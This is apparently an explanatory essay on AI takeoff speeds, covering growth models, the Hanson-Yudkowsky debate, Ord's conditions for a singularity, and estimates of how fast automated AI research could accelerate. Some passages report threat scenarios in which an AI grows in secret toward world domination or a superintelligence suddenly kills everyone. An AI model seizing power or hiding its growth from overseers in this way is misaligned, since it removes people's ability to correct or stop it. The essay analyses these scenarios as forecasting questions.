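A takeoff can also count as slow under this test when the growth rate nearly doubles every year. Suppose the growth rate rises smoothly and is multiplied by x each year. The economy then at least doubles in the four years before its first one-year doubling as long as x + 1/x⁴ is no more than 2, which holds for x up to about 1.93. At that limit, an economy growing at 3% today would begin its first one-year doubling in a little over four years.

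Christiano chose the threshold so that a fast takeoff would be faster than historical precedent. AI Impacts checked this by looking for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this standard.

One weakness is that the test measures AI only through its effect on total output. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part begins at 0.1% of output and doubles every six months, while the rest grows at 3% a year. The first one-year doubling of total output starts after about four and a half years. In the four years before that, output grows by only about 67%, so the takeoff counts as fast. Yet the AI part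 has grown at the same rate throughout, and was at first too small to noticeably affect the total.

Yudkowsky objects to the test for nearly the opposite reason. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expects economic growth to stay around 5% a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone, leaving nobody to measure growth of 3,000%. He would accept that the takeoff is "fast" in Christiano's sense if an AI consuming the solar system counts as economic output, but this is an odd way to describe his view. He thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker AI from raising output much. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little when design is no longer what delays vaccines.

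The underlying disagreement is about whether AI progress will be discontinuous. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as much effect on the world. Yudkowsky grants that there will be a precursor but doubts it will matter much. He notes that an hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, the pile of uranium and graphite was almost as good but did nothing useful. He also says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but nowhere near 10% of the human effect on the environment.

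Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers constantly select for it. Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small change to an ape brain evidently produced very general abilities, so such changes exist. That seems right, but it gives no strong reason to think developers will find one before weaker systems have had years to change the economy. Yudkowsky himself accepts that today's training methods may produce somewhat smoother progress than evolution did.

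### Hanson, Yudkowsky and who pulls ahead

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument that the two began on a shared blog in 2008. They agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century and that its impact would be almost unprecedented. They disagreed most about whether a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

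In a passage from IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that Econlib (2008) quotes, Hanson estimated that the next jump between economic eras would speed up growth between 60-fold and 250-fold if it followed the pattern of the last two. He wrote that world output, which was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, would then double in a week to a month. (His multiples give three weeks to three months.) If output doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in a year.

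The transition to this pace would be much more gradual. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson expecting it to take roughly a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal problems with AI systems' goals. If growth sped up steadily over those ten years, from one doubling every 15 years to one every month, the growth rate would be multiplied by about 1.7 each year. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

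In Muehlhauser (2016), *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Hanson describes the local explosion he rejects as starting from resources that are tiny on a global scale and depending on one big innovation in software architecture. He estimated that growing from there to world domination would take more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings. Doing so within a week would require one doubling every three hours.

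Yudkowsky didn't accept these numbers. He imagined that an AI would take some years of work to reach a critical point, then gain two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular machines, and more after that. He also wrote that a FOOM lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week, though he defined FOOM as taking "weeks or hours". Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep a secret for two years.

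So speed matters to the dispute partly because it limits how long others have to catch up. But the two sides would still disagree if they settled on a duration, because they have different ideas about where powerful minds come from. Hanson thinks a mind is powerful mainly because of its content, the knowledge and routines it has accumulated. He compares it to New York. Someone could build a city with better roads and pipes in the desert, but few people would move there, because most of New York's value comes from the number of people doing specific things in it. On this view, a small team would have to get most of its AI's content from the rest of the world, and would struggle to outgrow everyone it depended on.

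Yudkowsky thinks architecture matters more. In 2011 he guessed that researchers were perhaps ten deep insights away from understanding intelligence. If so, one team might find the last insight before the others, and its AI could then learn what it needed from data that anyone can get.

Both of them appealed to history. Hanson pointed out that later transitions had been less lopsided than the arrival of humans, and he credited the difference to information leaking more easily. Farming spread about equally through farmers taking over land and through neighbours copying them, and Edinburgh gained something from industrialising early without conquering anyone. He also cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team built tools for building better tools in the 1960s and publicly demonstrated the first computer mouse. The team never came close to dominance, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s.

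Yudkowsky thought these were the wrong comparisons because Engelbart's tools did not change the brains of the people using them. He added that, unlike firms in an economy, AI projects mostly wrote their own code and took little from one another, much as species do not exchange genes. This described the field in 2011, and it supports concentration only while it remains true.

### A jump to a higher constant rate

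Suppose AI raises world growth from 3% to 50% a year within a few years, and growth then stays at 50%. Output now grows exponentially, doubling about every 20 months. After twenty years at this rate, it is more than 3,000 times as large.

Hanson defines a takeoff as a jump of this kind, although this one is smaller than the last two. Anyone who requires the growth rate to keep rising would call it exponential growth with an unusual start. Christiano's test does not clearly classify it, since output doubles in four years but never in one. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* has a "no takeoff" category for people who doubt that AI will make growth very fast, but defines it in two ways. This case fits the first definition, that output never doubles in a single year, but not the second, that growth never exceeds perhaps 30% a year.

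### Milestones in automating AI research

Another approach measures how quickly AI becomes able to automate cognitive work. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This measures what AI could do, so slow adoption by firms does not lengthen the takeoff.

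The estimated length of a takeoff depends heavily on which tasks are counted. Assuming that AI able to do all cognitive tasks arrives by 2100, Davidson gave about a 10% chance that the takeoff would last less than three months. When he counted only AI research tasks, from 20% to 100% of them, he gave about the same chance that it would last less than a year. He expects AI to automate its own research before the rest of the economy, so automated research would already be speeding up AI progress when the economy-wide takeoff begins.

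Forecasts from 2025 rely heavily on research milestones. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April of that year, starts its takeoff at a "superhuman coder", which does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human engineers, but faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The next milestones are a superhuman AI researcher, which does the same for all of AI research, including choosing experiments; a system vastly better at research than any human; and a system much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The length of the takeoff is the time from the superhuman coder to the last of these systems. In December 2025 the same group released a new model that starts takeoff at an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff.

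*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts later, once AI has fully automated AI research, and estimates how many years of progress at the recent pace would fit into one year. It therefore forecasts speed relative to a baseline, while *AI 2027* forecasts the time between capabilities. Christiano's later estimate of about 30% for a fast takeoff refers to his test of world output, which might not show either kind of takeoff until after it was over.

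## Growth faster than exponential, with and without a singularity

The growth rate in a takeoff can keep rising without leading to a vertical asymptote. If the rate rises past every limit but is finite on every date, growth overtakes every exponential without ever becoming infinite. Whether there is a vertical asymptote depends on how strongly progress feeds back on itself and, as Ord argues, on how long each round of feedback takes.

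### The growth exponent

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With a growth exponent r of 0.5, that factor is about 1.41, so if the first doubling takes two years, the second takes 2.8 years and the third takes four. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 1.1, each takes about 7% less time than the last, and with r = 2, each takes half as long.

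If the factor is below 1, the doubling times have a finite sum, and A becomes infinite after that time. Otherwise, their sum grows without limit and A never becomes infinite. The singularity, when there is one, comes after 1/((r − 1)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. This is why the hyperbolas in the earlier worked comparison diverged after 2.9 and 29 years. With the same start and r = 1.001, divergence would take about 2,900 years.

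The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent r of 2 was enough to produce a singularity. *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) shows that lowering r towards 1 delays the singularity, which disappears only when r reaches 1. Knowing that r is above 1 therefore helps little in predicting the next few decades unless r is well above 1.

Such an exponent can arise even when new ideas keep getting harder to find. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

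dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. β is above 0, because the easiest discoveries come first. The exponent on A is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers is fixed.

Now let A be the computational efficiency of AI systems that do all the research. Research labour L is then CA, where C is the available computing power. Substituting CA for L raises the exponent on A to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 whenever λ is larger than β. Ord calls this a labour explosion because the AI researchers in the model need less and less computing power to run but don't become any smarter.

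### A test for other growth laws

Real feedback may not follow a power law at all, so Ord replaces kA^r with any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is superexponential if f(A) stays positive and the growth rate, f(A)/A, eventually passes every fixed level as A rises. To find out whether A also diverges, one adds up the time that the climb takes. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from A₀ to infinity is

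t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, there is a singularity at t*; otherwise, A grows without bound but stays finite at every finite time. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) uses the same test, called Osgood's criterion.

Under a power law, all superexponential growth leads to a singularity, but this is not true in general. Ord's counterexample is Kurzweil's f(A) = A log A, where log means the natural logarithm. The growth rate rises without limit, but the integral of 1/f(A), which is log log A, also rises without limit, though very slowly, so A never becomes infinite in finite time. The solution is A₀^(e^t), a double exponential, in which the logarithm of A itself grows exponentially. Growing from 10^10 to 10^100 therefore takes as long as growing from 10^100 to 10^1000.

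The table compares six growth laws that all start at 1 and initially grow at the same rate. One unit of time is 1 divided by that initial rate, or about 2.9 years if growth starts at 35% a year. Adding 1 to the logarithm, as Moravec does, keeps the starting rates equal.

| f(A) | Time to reach 1,000 | Time to reach a million | Time to reach 10^100 | Time to diverge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √A | 61 | 1,998 | 2 × 10^50 | never |
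| A | 6.9 | 13.8 | 230 | never |
| A(1 + log A) | 2.07 | 2.70 | 5.44 | never |
| A^1.1 | 4.99 | 7.49 | 10.0 | 10 |
| A(1 + log A)² | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.996 | 1 |
| A² | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |

Whether a growth law has a singularity is a poor guide to how soon it reaches a given level. Growth at the rate A(1 + log A) has no singularity, but it reaches a million in about a third of the time taken by growth at the rate A^1.1, which does have one, and it is still ahead at 10^100.

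Growth that reaches a singularity isn't always hyperbolic. Ord notes that with f(A) = A(log A)², A eventually outpaces every hyperbola, although less of its growth comes in the final moment. With f(A) = e^A, A lags behind any hyperbola until just before it diverges.

### Moravec's threshold and Kurzweil's logarithm

Moravec had been looking for the boundary between exponential and singular growth since the 1990s. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to world knowledge multiplies computer speed. One discovery might halve the computation that a task needs, while another doubles the number of circuits that fit in a given space. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed becomes infinite in a finite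 time. This still happens when steady human effort is included, although growth looks roughly exponential for a while.

Moravec thought the assumption was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, so he weakened it. Growth is exponential if computing power is proportional to knowledge, but the singularity returns if computing power is proportional to the square of knowledge. That could happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. He found the cases in between hard to solve and guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too rapid to compute.

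His 2003 equations showed otherwise. Multiplying A by 1 + log A produces a double exponential, and squaring that factor restores the singularity. Multiplying by log log A as well gives a triple exponential, and each further nested logarithm adds another exponential. These multiple exponentials are all computable and do not diverge in finite time, but raising the last factor to any power above 1 makes A diverge. The threshold for a singularity is therefore the product A log A log log A and so on, which lies above A but below A^1.000001.

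Kurzweil bases his preference for A log A on an argument about the value of a network, which Sandberg quotes. In this argument, the internet's value to each user grows only with the logarithm of the number of users, so its total value to n users grows as n log n. In *The Singularity is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected growth rates so steep that they would "appear essentially vertical", though mathematically still finite.

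Ord gives a similar argument for AI research. If each AI researcher contributes in proportion to the logarithm of the number of researchers, A, perhaps because they benefit a little from each other's work, then A grows at a rate proportional to A log A. He finds this plausible but fragile, because duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could slow growth to exponential or slower.

Kurzweil's published model produces a double exponential because knowledge grows in proportion to itself multiplied by the available computing resources, which increase exponentially on a fixed schedule. Sandberg sees no clear reason for that schedule, since a growing stock of knowledge could also enrich the economy that pays for the computers. He argues that with this kind of feedback, Kurzweil's model would have a finite-time singularity too.

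### Two types of growth explosion

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In Type I, growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time. In Type II, output becomes infinite in finite time. The A log A case is Type I, and hyperbolic growth is always Type II.

Their example of a Type I explosion is an economy in which machines do every task in producing goods. Output is then A, the level of technology, multiplied by the capital stock K. Ignoring wear and tear, output grows at a rate of g + sA, where g is the growth rate of A and s is the share of output invested. Suppose that g is 2% a year and sA starts at 10%. The economy grows at 12% a year at first, 22% after 35 years and 42% after 70. So the growth rate in a Type I explosion can take about 40 years to double, which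 is slower than the word "explosion" suggests.

Automating research has a stronger effect:

dA/dt = KA^φ

A diverges as long as φ is above 0, even if φ is well below 1, because better ideas raise output, some of that output becomes new capital, and the capital produces more ideas. If capital grew in proportion to A, the equation would become dA/dt = A^(1+φ), a power law with a growth exponent above 1. The exponent on A in a single equation can therefore understate the feedback in the whole economy.

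If φ is negative because discoveries get harder to find, the growth rate in the same simplified equation falls. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing and argue that AI might solve problems with the fishermen, but "it would not change what is in the pond". A superintelligence might also make very rapid progress on some tasks while progress on other essential tasks stayed slow. Intelligence could then diverge in the model while output did not.

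Growth can explode without machines taking over every task. Aghion and colleagues give an example in which automating half the tasks in production and half in research leads to a Type II explosion if new ideas raise output strongly enough. Jones later marked one step of the proof as wrong and credited the economist Philip Trammell with a correct one, so the result stands. It assumes, however, that plentiful machine work can make up reasonably well for scarce human work. If the two are poor substitutes, the tasks that only people can do hold growth back until machines can do every task.

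Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* uses the same two terms and distinguishes both from a permanent increase in the growth rate. The Industrial Revolution brought such an increase, from near zero to a little over 2% a year. A growth rate that rises for decades towards a fixed limit also counts as a permanent increase, because it neither becomes infinite nor rises without limit.

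Aghion and colleagues think Kurzweil expects Type I growth and Vinge appears to expect Type II. Kurzweil's own remarks fit Type I. Vinge is harder to classify because he gave no equation and defined the singularity as the point where existing models fail.

### Why discrete steps change the result

All the equations so far assume that feedback is continuous, so any increase in A immediately speeds up further growth. Real feedback involves delays. Ord's example is a microphone that picks up the sound of its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps at that interval. Similarly, a better chip design or training method developed by an AI system can benefit the next system only once it is finished and in use. One round may take months or years.

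In a step-by-step version of the model, each round of feedback adds f(A) to A:

A(n+1) = A(n) + f(A(n))

If A starts at 1 and each step adds f(A) = A², A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and passes ten trillion on the sixth step. This is double exponential growth. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², with the same starting value, diverges at time 1, when the step-by-step version has reached 2.

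The step-by-step version cannot diverge at any particular step, whatever f is, because only finitely many steps come before it and each adds a finite amount. If every step takes the same length of time, this also rules out a singularity on any date.

Steps can become shorter, though. Ord calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the generation time, by analogy with the interval between parents' births and their children's. He writes T(n) for the length of the nth round and A(n) for capability after it. His theorem is that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

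- the generation times T(1) + T(2) + T(3) + … add up to a finite total
- A(n) grows without bound

Ord calls the requirement that the total time be finite the Zeno condition, because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite period. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date. If the total time is finite but capability has a bound, A cannot pass that bound even after infinitely many rounds. If the total time is finite and capability has no bound, A passes every finite level before that time runs out.

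Neither condition can compensate for a failure of the other. Ord gives the example of a loop whose nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it becomes 2, 8 and 2,048, and then a number with 620 digits. But there is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit.

In his contrasting example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A. All the rounds together take about 100.6 units. The amounts added keep shrinking, but their sum is infinite, so A diverges at that time.

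In the loop with a singularity, A starts at 1 and has reached only about 460 when one unit of time remains before the singularity, after roughly 10^200 rounds. The loop without a singularity passes that level in its third round, less than two units of time after it begins. Ord uses the two loops to show how sharp the boundary between these kinds of growth is, but they also show that the boundary may matter little to people living through the growth.

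Moravec worked out that a singularity requires the nth generation of machines to be faster than the first by a factor of more than n log n log log n and so on, the same chain of logarithms he found for continuous growth. A speed-up proportional to n² is enough, but one proportional to n is not.

One could object that AI companies run many overlapping projects, so progress is smoother than a series of steps. Ord also considers continuous growth with a delay, where today's progress depends on capability some fixed time ago. This growth can also be superexponential, but it cannot produce a singularity. During any period as long as the delay, progress depends only on earlier, finite levels of capability, so capability cannot become infinite within that period or, by the same argument, within the next.

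Doubling time is the wrong quantity for this test because it depends on both the length of a round and the size of the gain. Suppose every round takes six months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on. The doubling time falls from six months to three months, then to six weeks, then to about three weeks, and continues towards zero. But each round contains twice as many doublings as the last, so each round's doublings still take six months altogether, and there is no singularity.

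### Solomonoff's model with a minimum generation time

Solomonoff's calculation was the first of this kind. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected the cost of computing to keep halving about every four years. Once the artificial research community was as large as the human one, it would halve every two years. His equations were

dc/dt = Rx

d(log x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the research community, including machines, with the human community counted as 1. Computing power per dollar is x, R is the rate of spending on AI, and the constant a is set so that x doubles every four years when c is 1. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machine capacity equal to that of the whole human community.

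Combining the equations gives dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, which behaves like a power law with exponent 2 once c is large. Solomonoff calculated that c would become infinite after 4.62 years with R = 1, 11.11 years with R = 0.1 and 21.51 years with R = 0.01. An exact solution gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. Spending one hundredth as much money therefore delays the singularity by only about 17 years.

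He did not expect growth to become infinite, and wrote that infinities in science are usually a sign that the equations are breaking down. He was least certain of the assumption that computing costs would keep falling. In his middle case, he thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

In Ord's simpler version, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before:

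2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

The total time is finite and speed doubles without limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold. Now suppose each round takes at least a certain minimum time, because factories have to make the new chips or the next model has to train. The table shows computer speed relative to the start.

| Years since start | No minimum | Minimum of one month | Minimum of three months |
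|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | diverges | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | – | 262,144 | 512 |
| 6 | – | about 1.1 billion | 8,192 |

Both minimums remove the singularity, and even a minimum of one second would do so. Once rounds reach their minimum length, the gain per round determines the shape of the curve. A fixed amount per round gives linear growth and a fixed percentage gives exponential growth, as in the table. If the percentage rises without limit, growth remains superexponential but never reaches a singularity.

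Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving pretraining, the main stage of training a model, takes months. An AI system might rewrite its scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds, but he expects gains from this alone to run out quickly because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research. His theorem cannot prove this judgement about engineering, but the judgement is persuasive because it requires only that some essential step takes a minimum amount of time.

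Feedback can also be dangerous without causing explosive growth. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models feedback too weak to sustain the kind of chain reaction Yudkowsky describes, and finds that AI still reaches given levels of capability earlier than it would without feedback.

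### Using a singular model over a limited range

Some economists reject growth models with a singularity. Sandberg quotes one paper's criterion that a model of knowledge must never imply infinite knowledge at a finite date or zero knowledge at a finite date in the past. Among power laws, only the exponential meets both conditions. Sandberg thinks it unreasonable to demand that a highly simplified model hold for all time. Physicists also use theories of gravity that contain singularities, and treat the singularities as the limits of where the theories apply.

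A growth model can break down shortly before its singularity and still have been accurate over most of the range that matters. For example, a hyperbola with an exponent of 2 that diverges after four years reaches 1,000 times its starting level about a day and a half before the singularity. If a ceiling stopped growth abruptly at that level, the model would have been accurate throughout the thousandfold increase. An exponential with the same initial growth rate would have predicted less than a threefold increase by then.

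A singular model is usable over a shorter range if growth reaches a speed limit before it reaches a ceiling. With a minimum generation time of three months, Solomonoff's doublings leave the singular path after 3.75 years, when A is only 16 times its starting level. A singular model would be badly wrong from then on, even though A might still grow by many orders of magnitude.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses the vertical asymptote to estimate when a major change of regime will occur. This is reasonable only if the growth law fits until shortly before that date. Strictly, the date of the singularity is the latest the law could still hold. Something has to interrupt the growth before then, but the equation does not specify what.

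### Rising growth rates as evidence

Suppose that some measure of AI capability, A, grows at 10% a month, then at 20% and then at 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, Ord points out, A grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It reaches about 1,300 times its starting level after a year and eventually overtakes every exponential, but it is finite on every date. Someone who considers only power laws would conclude, in this case wrongly, that the growth exponent is above 1 and a singularity is coming.

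A small measurement error could be enough to confuse this curve with a hyperbola. If the rates are 10%, 15% and 30% at the end of three successive months, a hyperbola fits them perfectly and diverges at the end of the fourth. The two series differ only in the second month, by five percentage points. If the rate stops rising after the third month, growth is exponential from then on.

Even noise-free data could not show whether the integral is finite, because that depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and observations always stop at some finite level. Ord considers a period of increasing returns some evidence for an explosion, but returns could later fall, just as slow growth could later become much faster.

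Jafari and colleagues propose a test that estimates p, the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. If p stays above 1 by a fixed margin at all higher levels of capability, capability becomes infinite in a finite time, and if p is never above 1, it doesn't. The test is limited because a company can measure p only at levels that its systems have already reached.

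The estimate also depends on where the scale starts. If a quantity grows exponentially from 1, p is exactly 1. Adding 100 to every value raises p to 101 at the start, and p is still 2 when the original quantity reaches 100. It then approaches 1 but stays above it, although the underlying exponential growth has not changed.

Kendiukhov's model shows why even a long and precise record of past growth may not help predict a singularity. While people design AI systems, the growth rate depends on human intelligence, which stays constant, so progress is exponential. When AI reaches the human level, it takes over the design work and growth becomes hyperbolic. For example, if AI is measured by processor performance that doubles every 18 months, and people start out 100 times as intelligent as machines, AI takes over the design work after ten years and the singularity follows about two years later.

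If the growth rate after the handover were instead proportional to the logarithm of A, there would be no singularity. The data from the first ten years would be the same in both cases. Kendiukhov suggests that growth could start to accelerate before the handover, as AI takes over part of the work, and that this could give some early indication of the later curve.

Generation times would provide a different kind of evidence. Ord suggests that leading AI companies could be required to report theirs, particularly for pretraining and for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns from how well it performs tasks. If those times stopped falling while training remained essential to every round, singular growth would be impossible, no matter how quickly monthly growth rates were rising.

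## Whether AI research can speed itself up enough for a takeoff

Which of these growth laws AI might follow depends on how strongly progress in AI speeds up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses growth models to show that AI could automate all of its own research and progress could still slow down. The paper also objects to Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines, since each new design may be harder to find than the last.

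Chalmers tried to close part of the gap with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If machines that are 10% more intelligent than their designers can design successors that are 10% more intelligent again, the process continues. For present-day AI, the argument needs four premises:

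1. AI can do the work of AI research.
2. Better AI does this work better, faster or in more copies.
3. The extra research outweighs the rising difficulty of new ideas.
4. No other input, such as computing power or data, holds the loop back.

Thorstad thinks the growth assumptions in this argument lack support. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but the argument also requires growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this initially so implausible that a few suggestive considerations can't make it credible. His objection is fair for that hypothesis, but a takeoff that fits ten years of progress into one would need the loop to keep working for much less time, so weaker evidence could support it.

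### Whether AI can do the research

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that AI companies have published about their own research and development (R&D). At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

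Chan and colleagues also estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of tests, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. They allow for an error of about tenfold in either direction. The calculation assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems, which could easily be wrong for the first such system.

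One objection is that AI may remain unable to do some research tasks. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may lack "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. Taste seems to be improving, at least on small decisions. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. But choosing a good next step is much easier to test than choosing a research direction that pays off after a year.

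Even a few tasks that stay hard to automate could greatly limit the speed-up. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be sped up and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. One reply is that a tenfold speed-up would already be enormous, and that the limit rises as AI takes over more of the work, reaching a hundredfold at 99%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, so this reply depends on a guess about the last few per cent of the work.

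### Intelligence and design ability

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, a founder of computer science. He argues that a relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person allowed Turing to design a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections seem right, and the example gives little reason to expect proportionate gains over many generations of machines.

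Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other measures. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

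However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Every 400 points added to a chess rating multiplies the player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so linear growth in the rating is exponential growth in those odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to produce a measure of performance that grows exponentially, and about a year later METR published its time horizon, which does. That answers his challenge, although this growth also took exponentially growing computing power.

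Economic models mostly avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by counting AI researchers instead, as in Ord's labour explosion. This approach assumes that AI can already do a researcher's job, but it doesn't require a theory of intelligence.

### When more researchers outweigh harder ideas

The economic version of the argument starts from Jones's equation for idea production. Dividing both sides by A, the efficiency of AI software, gives its growth rate:

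growth rate of A = δL^λ A^(−β)

L is research labour, and λ and β again stand for duplicated work and the rising difficulty of ideas. More researchers raise the growth rate, while past progress lowers it by using up ideas. The two effects cancel when A grows λ/β times as fast as L. λ/β is the returns ratio, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Economists often call this ratio r. It differs from the growth exponent, which comes from the next step.

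If AI does all the research with a fixed amount of computing power, C, Ord's substitution of CA for L gives

growth rate of A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

Growth is hyperbolic when the returns ratio is above 1, exponential when it equals 1, and slower than exponential when it is below 1.

The table compares three cases in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use this figure, which is a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double the efficiency of training AI. Their example has λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The slowing case, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1, is included only for comparison.

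| | Returns ratio 1.4 | Returns ratio 1 | Returns ratio 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
| Tenth doubling | 12 days | 4.5 months | 29 months |
| All ten doublings | 18 months | 45 months | 11 years |

With a ratio of 1.4, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. About two months later, the rate of progress in the equation becomes infinite. Chan and colleagues don't expect that to happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

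The returns ratio determines whether growth speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on the difference between λ and β. With the ratio still at 1.4, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

A ratio below 1 doesn't rule out a large burst of progress either. Suppose that automation multiplies research labour by 1,000 overnight, roughly the step from thousands of people to millions of AI researchers. In the slowing case, progress at first becomes about 126 times as fast, then returns to its old pace after about 19 months, by which time efficiency has grown ten-million-fold. Most definitions would count this as a takeoff, even though growth slows throughout. But the scenario is hard to believe, because it assumes that a thousand times as many researchers can work in parallel without needing more computers for experiments.

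### Estimates of the returns ratio

Thorstad's main argument against rapid growth is that good ideas become harder to find, no matter who looks for them. Aghion and colleagues made the same point with their fishing comparison. The model includes this effect as β, but research productivity can fall even when the returns ratio is high.

Under Moore's law, chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Because of the 18-fold fall in research productivity, keeping up that pace took about 18 times as much research, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the doublings of output by the doublings of input gives a returns ratio of about 5. If chip designs could have multiplied their own research input, growth would have exploded. The comparison favours the takeoff argument, though, because chip research received more equipment as well as more people, while a software-only loop adds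 only labour.

Dividing the growth of output by the growth of input in this way is a standard method. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) explains that the results depend heavily on what is counted as input and output. Economists have measured research input by spending or by the number of researchers, and output by patents or productivity. Two earlier meta-analyses found that a larger stock of ideas makes new ones only slightly harder to find, but that extra research effort at any one time has fairly strong diminishing returns. The first finding implies a small β, which raises the returns ratio, and the second implies a small λ, which lowers it.

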